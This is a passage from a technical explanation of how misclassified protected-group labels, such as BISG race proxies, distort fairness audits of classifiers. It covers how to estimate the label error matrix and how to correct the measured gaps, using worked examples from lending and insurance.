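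The first term is the shrunken true gap, and D is the amount added by the link between errors and decisions. When the minority's true rate is 72%, the first term is +1.4 points and D is −8.3 points. D can be nonzero even when the true gap is zero, so a measured gap above the tolerance no longer shows that the true gap is above it.

### When the proxy and the classifier share inputs

A proxy that uses the same information as the classifier may partly reproduce its decisions. In 2021 Awasthi and colleagues constructed an extreme case, in which the most accurate possible proxy copies the decision exactly. The classifier accepts everyone with a certain feature, and the proxy has nothing else that distinguishes one person from another. For 600 people, the construction gives these numbers:

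| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y = 1, accepted | 100 | 100 |
| Y = 1, rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Y = 0, accepted | 100 | 0 |
| Y = 0, rejected | 0 | 100 |

Two thirds of the accepted people belong to group 1, and two thirds of the rejected people belong to group 0. The best guess of a person's group from the decision alone is therefore 1 for everyone accepted and 0 for everyone rejected. With these labels, the measured true positive rates are 100% for group 1 and 0% for group 0, the largest gap possible, although the true positive rate is actually 50% in both groups. Assigning the labels by coin toss would, on average, have given the correct gap of zero.

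This classifier has a real gap in false positive rates, so it should fail an equalized-odds audit anyway. But the proxy's errors can also create gaps for a classifier that satisfies equalized odds. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 800 in group 1 and 200 in group 0 would repay. In both groups the classifier accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of the rest, so it accepts 680 people from group 1 and 320 from group 0. A proxy that uses only the classifier's input is again most accurate when it copies the decision, assigning accepted people to group 1 and rejected people to group 0. The measured gaps in true and false positive rates are then both 100 points.

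Real proxies use only some of the same information as the classifier. In Awasthi and colleagues' experiment on US census data, the classifier predicted high income, and the seven programs predicted gender using features that also help to predict income, such as occupation and marital status. The actual gap between men's and women's true positive rates was 11.5 points.

| Program that guessed gender | Accuracy (%) | Measured gap (points) |
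| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 84.5 | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3 | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8 | 20.5 |
| Logistic regression, five features | 83.4 | 13.5 |
| Logistic regression, four features | 83.4 | 14.5 |
| Neural network | 83.4 | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7 | 12.0 |

The support vector machine and the neural network differ in accuracy by less than half a point, yet the gap measured with one is twice the gap measured with the other. This can happen because the measured gap depends on which people are mislabeled, while accuracy depends only on how many are. For example, if a program mostly mistakes low-paid men for women, the income classifier will appear to treat women more harshly than it does.

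### When the classifier uses the recorded group

Label errors are tied most directly to the classifier's decisions when the recorded group is one of its inputs, because a wrong label can then change the decision. Suppose that, among applicants who would repay, the classifier accepts 80% of those recorded as majority and 60% of those recorded as minority, whatever their true group, so the measured gap is 20 points. If 30% of the minority members among these applicants are recorded as majority and 5% of the majority members as minority, the true acceptance rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66% for the minority and 79% for the majority. The true gap is 13 points, so an audit with a 15-point tolerance would wrongly fail the classifier.

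Adjusting a classifier to equalize its rates across recorded groups can also link errors in the recorded group to the classifier's decisions. Leaving the group out of the inputs may not prevent this. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) note that the best fairness-adjusted predictor that doesn't use the group as an input implicitly infers it from the other features.

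### When errors follow income and neighbourhood

BISG's error rate for Black voters in North Carolina is about 25 percentage points higher in the richest areas than in the poorest. If richer applicants are also accepted for loans more often, accepted Black applicants will be labeled White more often than rejected ones, as in the invented-gap example.

Rare surnames are one cause. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) studied voters whose surnames are missing from the Census Bureau's table, which omits the surnames of about 10% of Americans. BISG can use only these voters' addresses, so it gives all of them in the same neighbourhood the same probabilities. Its predictions were worst for White voters in the poorest neighbourhoods and for Black and Hispanic voters in the richest. A model trained on full names greatly reduced these differences.

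Dasanaike and Imai conclude that missing surname information accounts for much of the income pattern. But it cannot explain most of the rise among Black voters, because only about 8% of those in their sample had unlisted surnames, too few to raise the overall error rate by 25 points. A likelier explanation is that many Black and White Americans share surnames, which gives the address more weight.

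Errors vary with personal traits as well as neighbourhood. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) compared BISG with race judged from photographs for small-business borrowers. Among borrowers whom either method identified as Black, BISG was 27 percentage points less likely to miss those in ZIP codes with an above-median Black population and 5 points more likely to miss those with a postgraduate degree.

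### Insurance premiums in North Carolina

The insurance data of Xin and colleagues show how much a link between labelling errors and prices can distort a gap. The premiums, from 100 ZIP codes, were average quotes for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so they varied only by ZIP code, age and gender. The proxy used names and ZIP codes, so both the prices and the labelling errors depended on ZIP code.

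Replacing actual premiums with group averages showed only the effect of mixing. The gaps measured with actual premiums also include the effect of errors tied to price, the counterpart of D. The table shows each group's extra monthly premium relative to White voters, in dollars.

| | True gap | Change from mixing | Change from errors tied to price | Measured gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 2.041 | −0.364 | +0.088 | 1.765 |
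| Black | 2.655 | −0.943 | +1.709 | 3.421 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | −1.022 | +0.799 | 3.323 |
| Other | 2.533 | −1.203 | +1.598 | 2.928 |

The two effects bias the measured gap in opposite directions in every row. For Hispanic voters they nearly cancel, leaving the measured gap 6% too small, but for Black voters the second effect is much larger and the measured gap is 29% too large. An auditor who saw only the Hispanic result might wrongly conclude that the proxy was accurate.

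Statistical controls did not remove the problem for Black voters. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black gap was 1.736 dollars using self-reported race and 2.272 dollars using the label, still 31% too large. The other groups' gaps using the label were within about 5% of the true ones.

Xin and colleagues also examined how the errors varied across ZIP codes. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number implied by the state's average share, the number of Black labels minus the number of Black voters rose by about 22. (Their printed formula subtracts labels from voters, but the reported averages match the group totals only if voters are subtracted from labels.) The proxy thus exaggerated differences in racial make-up between neighbourhoods, and premiums also varied with those differences. Even after allowing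 for racial make-up, ZIP codes with unexpectedly many labels for a group tended to have higher premiums for that group, though the evidence was weaker for Black voters.

These results are regression coefficients for prices, not differences in true or false positive rates, and the data contain no outcome Y. The mechanism applies to error rates too, because a measured true positive rate is also an average over everyone with a given label.

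### When lenders respond to the regulator's proxy

In small-business lending, BISG made the gap look smaller. Greenwald and colleagues studied applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online loan marketplace. By race as judged from photographs, lenders approved 8.5% of applications from non-Black people and 6.2% of those from Black people, a gap of 2.3 points. By BISG the gap was 1.3 points, or 43% smaller. (These are approval rates for all applicants, not true positive rates.)

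Mixing alone would explain some of this. In a model that Greenwald and colleagues fitted to the same data, a lender who ignores BISG has a true gap of 4.4 points, but the gap measured with BISG is 3.6 points, a reduction of 20%. The actual reduction was more than twice as large.

Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders respond to the way regulators measure them. A lender whose regulator uses BISG can improve its figures by approving people with a high BISG probability of being Black, whatever their actual race. It then approves more non-Black people with high probabilities and fewer Black people with low ones. In the model, when a regulator requires equal approval rates as measured by BISG, the measured rate is 8.07% for both groups, but the true rate is 7.15% for Black people and 8.24% for the other group.

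The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The understatement was larger at banks and other traditional lenders than at online lenders, which are more lightly regulated. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could have other causes.

An auditor cannot assume that BISG errs in the same direction every time. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies in which it overstated racial gaps, and a third in which the result depended on how the researchers used the probabilities. They also cite Jiahao Chen and colleagues, who in 2019 traced overstatement mainly to differences between neighbourhoods and showed that differences within neighbourhoods can have the opposite effect.

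### Testing for the link in a validation sample

With a validation sample, the auditor can test conditional independence directly by dividing the sample by true group and outcome, then comparing the share of wrong labels among accepted and rejected people within each of the four combinations. In the invented-gap example, among minority applicants who would repay, 40% of those accepted and 10% of those rejected have wrong labels. The auditor could not have detected this difference from the combined share of 31%.

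The next table shows how many minority applicants who would repay are needed in the sample for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. As in that example, it assumes that the true acceptance rate is 70% in both groups and that the majority's errors are random.

| Wrong labels among accepted | Wrong labels among rejected | Invented gap (points) | Minority applicants needed |
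| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 10% | 8.6 | 80 |
| 33% | 23% | 2.8 | 760 |
| 31.5% | 26.5% | 1.4 | 3,100 |

Minority applicants who would repay make up a tenth of the lender's applicants. A random sample would therefore need about 800 applicants to detect the first difference and 7,600, including about 760 from this group, to detect the second. Sampling equal numbers of accepted and rejected people reduces the 760 to about 630.

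The auditor should check the majority's errors especially closely, because in a large group even a small difference in error rates between accepted and rejected applicants misplaces many people. Suppose the records misclassify 30% of minority applicants at random, but list 2.9% of accepted and 10% of rejected majority applicants as minority. The majority's overall error rate is still 5%, yet the audit measures a gap of 8.1 points where none exists. In this example, a 7-point difference in the majority's error rates distorts the measured gap almost as much as a 30-point difference in the minority's. Detecting the 7-point difference takes a sample of about 400 majority applicants who would repay.

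Finding no significant difference in error rates does not prove that the errors are random. If a sample contains 80 minority applicants who would repay and shows equal error rates, the 95% confidence interval still allows a difference of about 22 points either way. A difference that large would create a false gap of about 6 points. The auditor should compare that possible gap with the tolerance instead of relying on the significance test.

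In 2020 Awasthi and colleagues proposed a single measure of how far conditional independence fails. It is the largest difference between the probability of any combination of decision and recorded group and the probability expected if the two were unrelated. For one true group and outcome, this equals the acceptance rate times the rejection rate times the difference in the recorded group's error rate between accepted and rejected people. In the invented-gap example it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, which looks small even though the false gap is 8.6 points.

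Small samples also inflate the measure. In a 2020 experiment with data on drug use, Awasthi and colleagues found values of about 0.03 and took them as a sign that independence might nearly hold. The test set had about 630 people, so chance alone would produce values of roughly that size. The separate error rates, with their confidence intervals, are more informative.

An auditor who uses BISG probabilities instead of labels cannot count wrong labels. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing a group's average predicted probability with its true share, separately for each decision. A proxy can pass this check for the whole population and fail it among people who received a loan. For an equalized-odds audit, the auditor would also have to run the check separately for each true outcome. Failing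 it does not prove that errors are tied to decisions, because random errors also cause a mismatch wherever there is a true gap.

### Arguing without a validation sample

Without a validation sample, the auditor has to judge whether label errors are independent of the decisions by considering how the labels and decisions were produced. This is easy for noise added for privacy but harder for proxies. In 2020, Awasthi and colleagues considered independence very plausible if one program predicts race from surnames and another predicts creditworthiness from income. In 2021, they tested a similar separation on English and German footballers. They guessed nationality from names and predicted wages from age and a skill rating, and the measure of dependence was only 0.017.

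Surnames may still be related to income within a broad racial category. Dasanaike and Imai note that Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans often have different surnames. If their incomes also differ, a proxy that recognizes some of these surnames better than others will make errors that are correlated with income. Adding addresses to the proxy, as BISG does, makes independence from income even harder to defend.

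Sometimes the auditor can at least argue which way the errors bias the measured gap. Suppose prosperous minority applicants are more likely than poor ones to be labeled majority, poor majority applicants are more likely than prosperous ones to be labeled minority, and prosperity raises the chance of acceptance within each true group and outcome. Every part of D then lowers the minority's measured rate relative to the majority's. If the minority's measured rate is still at least as high as the majority's, its true rate must be too, as long as the labels are better than random and sampling error is negligible. If its measured rate is lower, the auditor cannot tell from the labels alone whether there is a true gap.

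## Estimating the transition matrix

To correct a measured gap, the auditor needs an estimate of T among people with the same outcome. If errors in the recorded group are related to the classifier's decisions, the auditor needs separate matrices for accepted and rejected people, called local matrices. Under conditional independence, one global matrix works for both. With two groups and one outcome, a pair of local matrices has four unknowns, while a global matrix has two: e₁ (the share of the minority recorded as majority) and e₀ (the share of the majority recorded as minority).

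An auditor cannot estimate the transition matrix from ordinary audit data alone. In 2021, Awasthi and colleagues constructed two populations, one with a true gap of zero and the other with a true gap of 100 points, that look identical to an auditor who sees only features, outcomes, decisions and a proxy's labels. The auditor therefore also needs either some people's true groups or an assumption about how the proxy's errors arise.

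### Asking a sample of people

The most trustworthy route is a validation sample. The lender's auditor already knows each applicant's outcome, decision and recorded group, so only the true group is missing, and the auditor can use the other three to choose whom to ask. Suppose that, among the 5,000 applicants who would repay, the auditor asks half of those with the minority label and a tenth of those with the majority label. If everyone answers and chance plays no part, the results are:

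| Would repay | Asked | Answer "minority" | Answer "majority" | Each stands for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted, minority label | 290 | 210 | 80 | 2 people |
| Accepted, majority label | 322 | 18 | 304 | 10 people |
| Rejected, minority label | 160 | 140 | 20 | 2 people |
| Rejected, majority label | 88 | 12 | 76 | 10 people |

The auditor multiplies each count by the value in the last column, then divides the mislabeled total by the overall total within each true group. Among accepted minority members, 420 have the right label and 180 have the wrong one, so e₁ is 180/600, or 30%. Among rejected minority members, it is 120/400, also 30%. For the majority, e₀ is 160/3,200 among the accepted and 40/800 among the rejected, both 5%.

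Skipping the multiplication biases the estimated error rates. The raw counts contain 380 minority members, of whom 30 have the majority label, which gives an error rate of 8% instead of 30%. For the majority, the raw counts give 21% instead of 5%. *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) explains that how investigators choose the sample determines which error rates they can validly estimate from it. A sample chosen by recorded group directly gives the probability of the true group given the recorded group, but it gives T only after weighting.

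Choosing people by their label is common because a simple random sample may contain very few members of a small group. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 would contain about ten cases, and if a program detected nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would extend down to 60%. The paper suggests sampling equal numbers of people the program flags and people it does not.

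For an audit, this advice improves the estimate of e₀ but not of e₁. In the lender's sample of 860, the extra people with the minority label roughly halve the margin of error for e₀. The sample contains 380 minority members, against about 172 in a simple random sample of the same size, yet its 95% interval for e₁ runs from about 23% to 37%, slightly wider than the random sample's. Nearly all the uncertainty in e₁ comes from estimating how many minority members have the majority label, and the auditor found only 30 of them. An auditor who is mainly unsure how many minority members are mislabeled in the records should therefore question more people with the majority label.

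Sampling accepted and rejected people separately also matters, because accepted people are easier to reach. In the earlier example with a false gap of 8.6 points, the records mislabel 40% of accepted and 10% of rejected minority applicants, or 31% overall. An auditor who surveyed only borrowers would find 40% and have no sign that this rate was wrong for rejected applicants. If the rates turn out to be similar across subgroups, *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* recommends combining the subgroups to make the estimates more precise. Combining accepted and rejected people means assuming conditional independence, so the auditor should first check how large a difference the sample could have missed.

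#### People who do not answer

Non-response can distort T even in a well-designed sample, and the right correction depends on why people do not answer. Suppose that half of minority members and 80% of majority members answer, whatever their label. The weights in the table still give the right T, because each true group loses the same fraction of its correctly and incorrectly labelled members. Survey researchers often rescale the answers so that each cell matches its known total, but here that would distort T, giving an e₁ of 24% and an e₀ of 7%.

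Now suppose instead that response depends on the label, with half of those with the minority label answering and 80% of the others. Rescaling then gives the right answer, while the original weights give an e₁ of 41%. In both cases the auditor sees fewer answers from people with the minority label, so the auditor cannot tell from the response rates alone which correction is right. It seems sensible to compute T both ways and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

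*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025) examined health disparities measured before some patients' race had been recorded. The missing data distorted the disparities by amounts that varied with the groups, the health outcome and the geographic scale, and the direction of the distortion also varied. Inferring race from names and addresses did not reliably correct it. Volunteer samples are even harder to use. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) notes that a standard correction assumes a simple random validation sample and needs replacing when the sample is not one. Companies often have only volunteers. YouTube, for instance, asks its creators to report their demographics, and Zhu and colleagues warn that such data suffer from sampling bias.

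#### When the answers are wrong

Even complete answers may contain errors. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical tests, warn that treating one imperfect measure as the truth biases the estimated error rates of other measures. The two Census Bureau sources disagreed for 5.1% of people. If they were equally unreliable, each might be wrong for about half that share.

Suppose the answers in the lender's sample are wrong for 2.5% of people in each group, independently of the records. Among the 5,000 who would repay, 975 minority members and 100 majority members would answer "minority". The records list 30% of the 975 and 95% of the 100 as majority, so the apparent e₁ is 36% instead of the true 30%. The distortion is large because the majority is large, so even a small error rate adds many majority members to the group that answers "minority".

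### Errors added by design

If a privacy scheme produced the errors, the auditor can calculate T from its settings. The usual scheme is randomized response, in which software keeps a person's answer with a fixed probability and otherwise stores one of the other groups. A number ε ("epsilon") measures the privacy. Whatever label the software stores, it must be at most e^ε times as likely for a member of one group as for a member of another, so a small ε means strong privacy. For K groups, Mozannar and colleagues give the entries of T as

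P(Â = a | A = a) = e^ε / (K − 1 + e^ε),

P(Â = b | A = a) = 1 / (K − 1 + e^ε) for each other group b.

With two groups and ε = 1.1, e^ε is 3, so the software stores the right label with probability 3/4 and the wrong one with probability 1/4. It could do this by keeping half the answers and replacing the rest with coin tosses. With more groups, the same privacy costs much more accuracy:

| ε | Right labels, two groups | Right labels, five groups |
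| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 29% |
| 1 | 73% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 65% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% |

The auditor can also deliberately add such noise to a proxy's labels to protect people's privacy. Zhu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, for which the formula gives ε = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

This route requires the software to have worked as documented, which the auditor can partly check. With two groups and 75% of labels right, between 25% and 75% of the stored labels should be "minority", whatever the population's makeup. If only 20% of a large data set has that label, the published setting must be wrong.

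Using the published matrix as T also requires the answers to have been right before the software changed them. Suppose the lender applied this scheme to existing records that put 30% of the minority and 5% of the majority in the wrong group. The stored label would then be wrong for 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 40% of the minority and 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 27.5% of the majority. The published matrix gives 25% for both because it covers only the software's changes. The full T is the product of the matrix for the original errors and the published matrix, so the auditor still has to estimate the matrix for the original errors.

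### Error rates measured elsewhere

An auditor without true answers may be able to borrow error rates from a study of the same proxy. The first thing to check is which probability the study reports. The accuracy column of Xin and colleagues gives the reverse probability, but their counts of North Carolina voters also yield the rates that belong in T:

| | Members with the right label (%) | People with the label who belong (%) |
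| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 91.0 | 86.1 |
| Hispanic | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Black | 64.7 | 73.9 |
| Asian | 56.9 | 66.7 |
| Other | 13.4 | 20.0 |

Only the rates in the left column might hold in a population with a different mix of groups, because they are calculated within each true group. Among Black and White voters labeled either Black or White, 77% of those labeled Black are Black. With the same error rates in a population that is 5% Black, that share would be 34%.

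For BISG, though, T changes with the group mix, because the formula uses the neighbourhood's racial make-up. The applicant in the first section's BISG example had a 73% probability of being Black. Swapping the neighbourhood's figures for White and Black residents would give the same person an 86% probability of being White. So Black people in mostly White areas are more likely to get the wrong label, and error rates from one city may not hold in another.

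Marriage and age also affect T. Among the Hispanic women with changed surnames, Dasanaike's proxy was right for 72.5% of those who shared the new name with a Hispanic partner and 10.9% of those who shared it with a partner of another race. The proxy would be right for 66% of a lender's applicants from this population if 10% of them had a partner of another race, and for 48% if 40% did. The difference in accuracy between Hispanic men and women was 2.5 percentage points at ages 18 to 25 and 9.7 points at ages 36 to 50. Error rates from a whole voter file may therefore be wrong for a product that mostly attracts middle-aged married couples.

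Some published figures contain too little information to fill in T. Chalavadi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Argyle and Barber in which BISG was wrong for 15.1% of Florida voters overall but missed 99% of those in the "other" category, which can't be inferred from the overall rate. Studies of proxies also seldom have data on who would repay a loan or who got one, so an auditor who uses their error rates has to assume that the errors are unrelated to both.

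#### Using places with known group shares

Census data can sometimes reveal error rates without anyone's individual answer. Suppose that 10% of the people in one area and 40% of those in another belong to the minority, and that a proxy labels 11.5% and 31% of them as minority. If the error rates are the same in both areas, then

0.115 = 0.1(1 − e₁) + 0.9e₀,

0.310 = 0.4(1 − e₁) + 0.6e₀.

The solution is e₁ = 30% and e₀ = 5%. Chasalow and colleagues use this idea in lBISG, their 2026 extension of BISG. They sort names into clusters and regress each cluster's share of an area's population on the area's group shares to estimate how likely a member of each group is to have a name in each cluster. The method needs at least as many areas as groups, and no group's share can be the same combination of the other groups' shares in every area.

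The method gives wrong estimates if error rates vary with an area's minority share. Suppose the proxy correctly labels 50% of the minority in the first area and 80% in the second, with e₀ still 5%. It would then label 9.5% and 35% of residents as minority, and solving the equations would give a success rate of 86%, higher than in either area. More extreme failures produce impossible values. For every 100 additional Black voters in a ZIP code, Xin and colleagues' proxy added about 122 Black labels. With fixed error rates, the increase could never exceed 100, so this method would be useless for their labels. Chasalow and colleagues avoid part of the problem by clustering on names alone before using the area. Negative probabilities can still arise, and their program sets those to zero.

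### Three proxies and no true labels

Several proxies for the same people can also reveal their own error rates, because proxies that make separate mistakes rarely agree on a wrong label. Suppose three proxies have the same error rates and make mistakes independently of one another within each true group. Let π be the minority's share and t = 1 − e₁ the probability that a proxy labels a minority member correctly. Let c₁ be the share of people whom one given proxy labels as minority, c₂ the share whom two given proxies both label as minority, and c₃ the share whom all three do. Then

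c₁ = πt + (1 − π)e₀,

c₂ = πt² + (1 − π)e₀²,

c₃ = πt³ + (1 − π)e₀³.

The auditor can find the left-hand sides by counting. If all three proxies have the lender's error rates, c₁ is 18%, c₂ is 10% and c₃ is 6.87% among the applicants who would repay.

To solve the equations, write u for t + e₀ and v for t × e₀. Both t and e₀ are then solutions of x² = ux − v. Substituting this into the formulas for c₂ and c₃ gives two linear equations:

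c₂ = uc₁ − v,

c₃ = uc₂ − vc₁.

With the lender's figures, u is 0.75 and v is 0.035. The quadratic x² − 0.75x + 0.035 = 0 has the solutions t = 0.70 and e₀ = 0.05. The first of the three original equations then gives π = 20%.

Two proxies would not be enough, because c₁ and c₂ are only two numbers and there are three unknowns. Two are also too few if each proxy has its own error rates. There are then five unknowns, the four error rates and π, but only three independent numbers, because the frequencies of the four possible pairs of labels must add up to one. With three proxies, there are seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight possible label patterns give exactly seven independent numbers.

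Zhu and colleagues state two requirements for the method, which they also extend to more than two groups. The proxies must be informative, which with two groups means that e₁ + e₀ is below 1. Without this the auditor could not tell which solution is t. Agreement patterns would fit equally well if the minority were 80% of the applicants and got the minority label 5% of the time. The proxies must also be independent of one another and have the same error rates, given the true group. They need not be independent of the classifier, since the auditor can solve the equations separately for accepted and rejected people to get local matrices. (In the 2022 experiments, a global matrix often worked better on real proxies.)

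#### Why proxies based on names share their mistakes

Independence between proxies is hard to achieve. Every proxy that relies on surnames is likely to label a Hispanic woman White if she has taken a White husband's surname, and a Black man White if his surname is more common among White people. Training several programs on census tables or voter files does not help, because the name itself is misleading.

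When the proxies make the same mistakes, the equations overestimate their accuracy. If all three always gave the same label, the lender's c₁, c₂ and c₃ would all be 18%, and the equations would give t = 1 and e₀ = 0, a perfect proxy. If the proxies gave identical labels for a random half of the applicants and erred independently for the rest, the auditor would estimate that they miss 11% of the minority, when they actually miss 30%.

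Zhu and colleagues suggest running a chi-squared test on the proxies' labels as a rough check of independence. But any proxies that work will agree more often than chance, even if their errors are independent, so without the true groups the test cannot show whether they share mistakes. Three proxies with their own error rates give seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which leaves no spare frequencies to test the model. A fourth proxy would help, since it raises the unknowns to nine and the independent frequencies to fifteen.

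Proxies are better when they rely on different evidence, such as a name, a photograph and an old medical record. Zhu and colleagues also advise using proxies trained on different data sources, and consider independence more important than having more than three proxies. But in their test on criminal defendants, all three classifiers took names as input. For a data set of faces, they had only one proxy and constructed each person's other two labels from the people whose pictures were most similar. This assumes that similar-looking people have the same true group but not the same labelling errors, which seems doubtful for a classifier that labels people by appearance.

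Researchers who evaluate medical tests have the same difficulty. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* compared four tests for an infection in sheep and goats. Two of them detected the same biological process, so the researchers added terms to the model for dependence between their errors. An auditor could add such terms for name-based proxies too, but each term is another unknown, and estimating it requires more proxies or outside knowledge of its likely size.

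### Two proxies in two populations

An older method needs only two proxies. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that the error rates of two imperfect tests can be estimated if both tests are applied to two populations with different disease prevalence. In an audit, the tests are the proxies and the disease is minority membership. The six unknowns are four error rates and two minority shares, and the label patterns in each population supply three independent equations, for a total of six. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general rule that R tests need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations, so two tests need two populations and three tests need one.

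The lender's two outcomes could serve as the populations, since the minority makes up 20% of those who would repay and 40% of the others. Suppose two proxies both have its error rates. Each labels 18% of the first population as minority and both agree on 10%. In the second, the figures are 31% and 19.75%. The relation c₂ = uc₁ − v holds in both populations, with the same u and v:

0.1000 = 0.18u − v,

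0.1975 = 0.31u − v.

Subtracting gives u = 0.75 and then v = 0.035, as before.

The method still requires the two proxies to err independently given the true group, so the problem with names remains. It also requires each proxy to have the same error rates in both populations. This could easily fail for BISG labels, because BISG's errors vary with income and people who would repay may be richer than those who would not. With two proxies and two populations, the data are only just enough to solve the equations, so they cannot show whether the error rates differ.

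The auditor can at least check whether the minority's share differs enough between the two populations. If the shares are nearly the same, the two equations are almost identical, and small random errors in the counts can change the solution enormously. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* was designed to treat slaughterhouse animals and live animals as two populations, but their observed infection rates were too similar, so the analysis merged them and relied partly on prior assumptions about one test's accuracy.

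### Anchor points

Research on training classifiers with wrong labels offers another way to estimate the transition matrix, using anchor points, which are examples whose features make their true group certain. If the auditor could find applicants who certainly belong to the minority, the share of them with the majority label would estimate e₁. In practice, the auditor trains a model to predict the recorded label from the features and treats the people with the most confident predictions as anchor points.

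For a protected attribute, there may be no people whose group is obvious. Income and address do not determine how people describe their own race, and a distinctive surname may come from a spouse. Suppose the most clear-cut applicants have only an 80% probability of belonging to the minority. At the lender's error rates, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 5% = 57% of them have the minority label, so the auditor would estimate e₁ at 43% instead of the true 30%. If a few people's group is obvious, the records may label them more reliably than other members, which would make the estimate of e₁ too low.

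Anchor points fail when the label comes from a proxy and the program has the proxy's inputs. With enough data, the program learns to reproduce the proxy, so its predictions match the recorded labels and the estimated T is the identity matrix, as if no labels were wrong. When Zhu and colleagues tried one estimator of this kind, the results were almost the same as with no correction.

Large pretrained models offer a newer way to estimate how many labels are wrong. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with models trained on both images and text, partly for deepfakes, where nobody can verify the group of an AI-generated face. For an audit of real people, such a model is another imperfect reference. If it misclassified just 2.5% of each group, independently of the errors in the records, the lender's estimated e₁ would be 36%,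 the same as with the faulty survey answers. If it tended to make the same mistakes as the records, the estimate could be too low.

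## Correcting the audit with the transition matrix

An auditor with an estimate of T can undo the mixing of groups. A wrong label moves a person from one group's count to another's, but it does not change the person's outcome or the classifier's decision. The correction therefore adjusts counts of people, separately for each outcome, and converts them to rates only at the end.

### From recorded counts to true ones

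Take the applicants with one outcome. Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers who truly belong to the majority and the minority, and n̂₀ and n̂₁ the numbers with each label. On average,

n̂₀ = (1 − e₀)n₀ + e₁n₁,

n̂₁ = e₀n₀ + (1 − e₁)n₁.

In matrix form this is n̂ = Tᵀn, where Tᵀ ("T transposed") is T with its rows and columns swapped. Solving for the true counts gives n = (Tᵀ)⁻¹n̂. Under conditional independence the same equations hold for the accepted people alone, because their labels are wrong as often as everyone else's. The procedure is then:

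1. For each outcome, count the people with each label, and count the accepted people with each label.
2. Multiply both lists of counts by the inverse of Tᵀ.
3. Divide each group's corrected number of accepted people by its corrected total.
4. Subtract one group's rate from the other's to get the gap for that outcome.

With two groups, the second step is easy to do by hand. If N people have the outcome, then

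n₁ = (n̂₁ − e₀N) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

If all N people belonged to the majority, we would expect e₀N of them to be mislabeled as minority. Replacing a majority member with a minority member raises the expected number of minority labels by 1 − e₀ − e₁. We can therefore estimate the number of minority members by subtracting e₀N from the observed number of minority labels and dividing the result by 1 − e₀ − e₁.

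The lender's records mislabel 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority, so the divisor is 1 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.65. Of the 5,000 applicants who would repay, 900 are labeled minority, so the corrected minority count is (900 − 0.05 × 5,000)/0.65 = 1,000. The lender accepted 3,800 of these 5,000 applicants. Of those accepted, 580 are labeled minority, so the corrected count is (580 − 0.05 × 3,800)/0.65 = 600. The minority's corrected true positive rate is 600/1,000 = 60%.

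| | Would repay | Would not repay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority labels | 900 of 5,000 | 1,550 of 5,000 |
| Minority labels among the accepted | 580 of 3,800 | 295 of 700 |
| Corrected minority members | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| of these, accepted | 600 | 400 |
| Corrected majority members | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| of these, accepted | 3,200 | 300 |
| Measured gap (points) | 14.1 | 7.3 |
| Corrected gap (points) | 20 | 10 |

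The classifier passed the uncorrected audit with a tolerance of 15 points and now fails, as it should.

The divisor 0.65 cancels in the rate, leaving (580 − 190)/(900 − 250). The minority's corrected rate therefore depends on e₀ but not e₁, and the majority's on e₁ but not e₀. To correct the minority's rate, the auditor mainly needs to know how many majority members carry the minority label.

Auditors can easily forget to transpose the matrix, partly because authors arrange it differently. Xin and colleagues put the true groups in the columns, so their matrix needs no transposing. An auditor who inverted T without transposing it would get −577 minority and 4,346 majority members among the lender's applicants who would repay. These add up to 3,769 instead of 5,000, which reveals the mistake, since a correction should only move people between groups.

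### The matrix method in epidemiology and in fairness research

Epidemiologists call this the matrix method. *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data* (Tang, Lyles and colleagues, 2013) traces it to a formula that B. A. Barron published in 1977 for tables of disease against exposure. Barron allowed errors in both variables but assumed that the errors in each were unrelated to the other variable and its errors. *Correcting for Misclassification in Two-Way Tables and Matched-Pair Studies* (Greenland and Kleinbaum, 1983) extended the formula to cases such as sick people misreporting their exposure more often than healthy people. In an audit, the group replaces the exposure and the decision replaces the disease.

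Zhu and colleagues derived the same correction for fairness audits, but wrote it in terms of rates. For equalized odds, their appendix gives

h = (TᵀΛ)⁻¹ Λ̂ ĥ.

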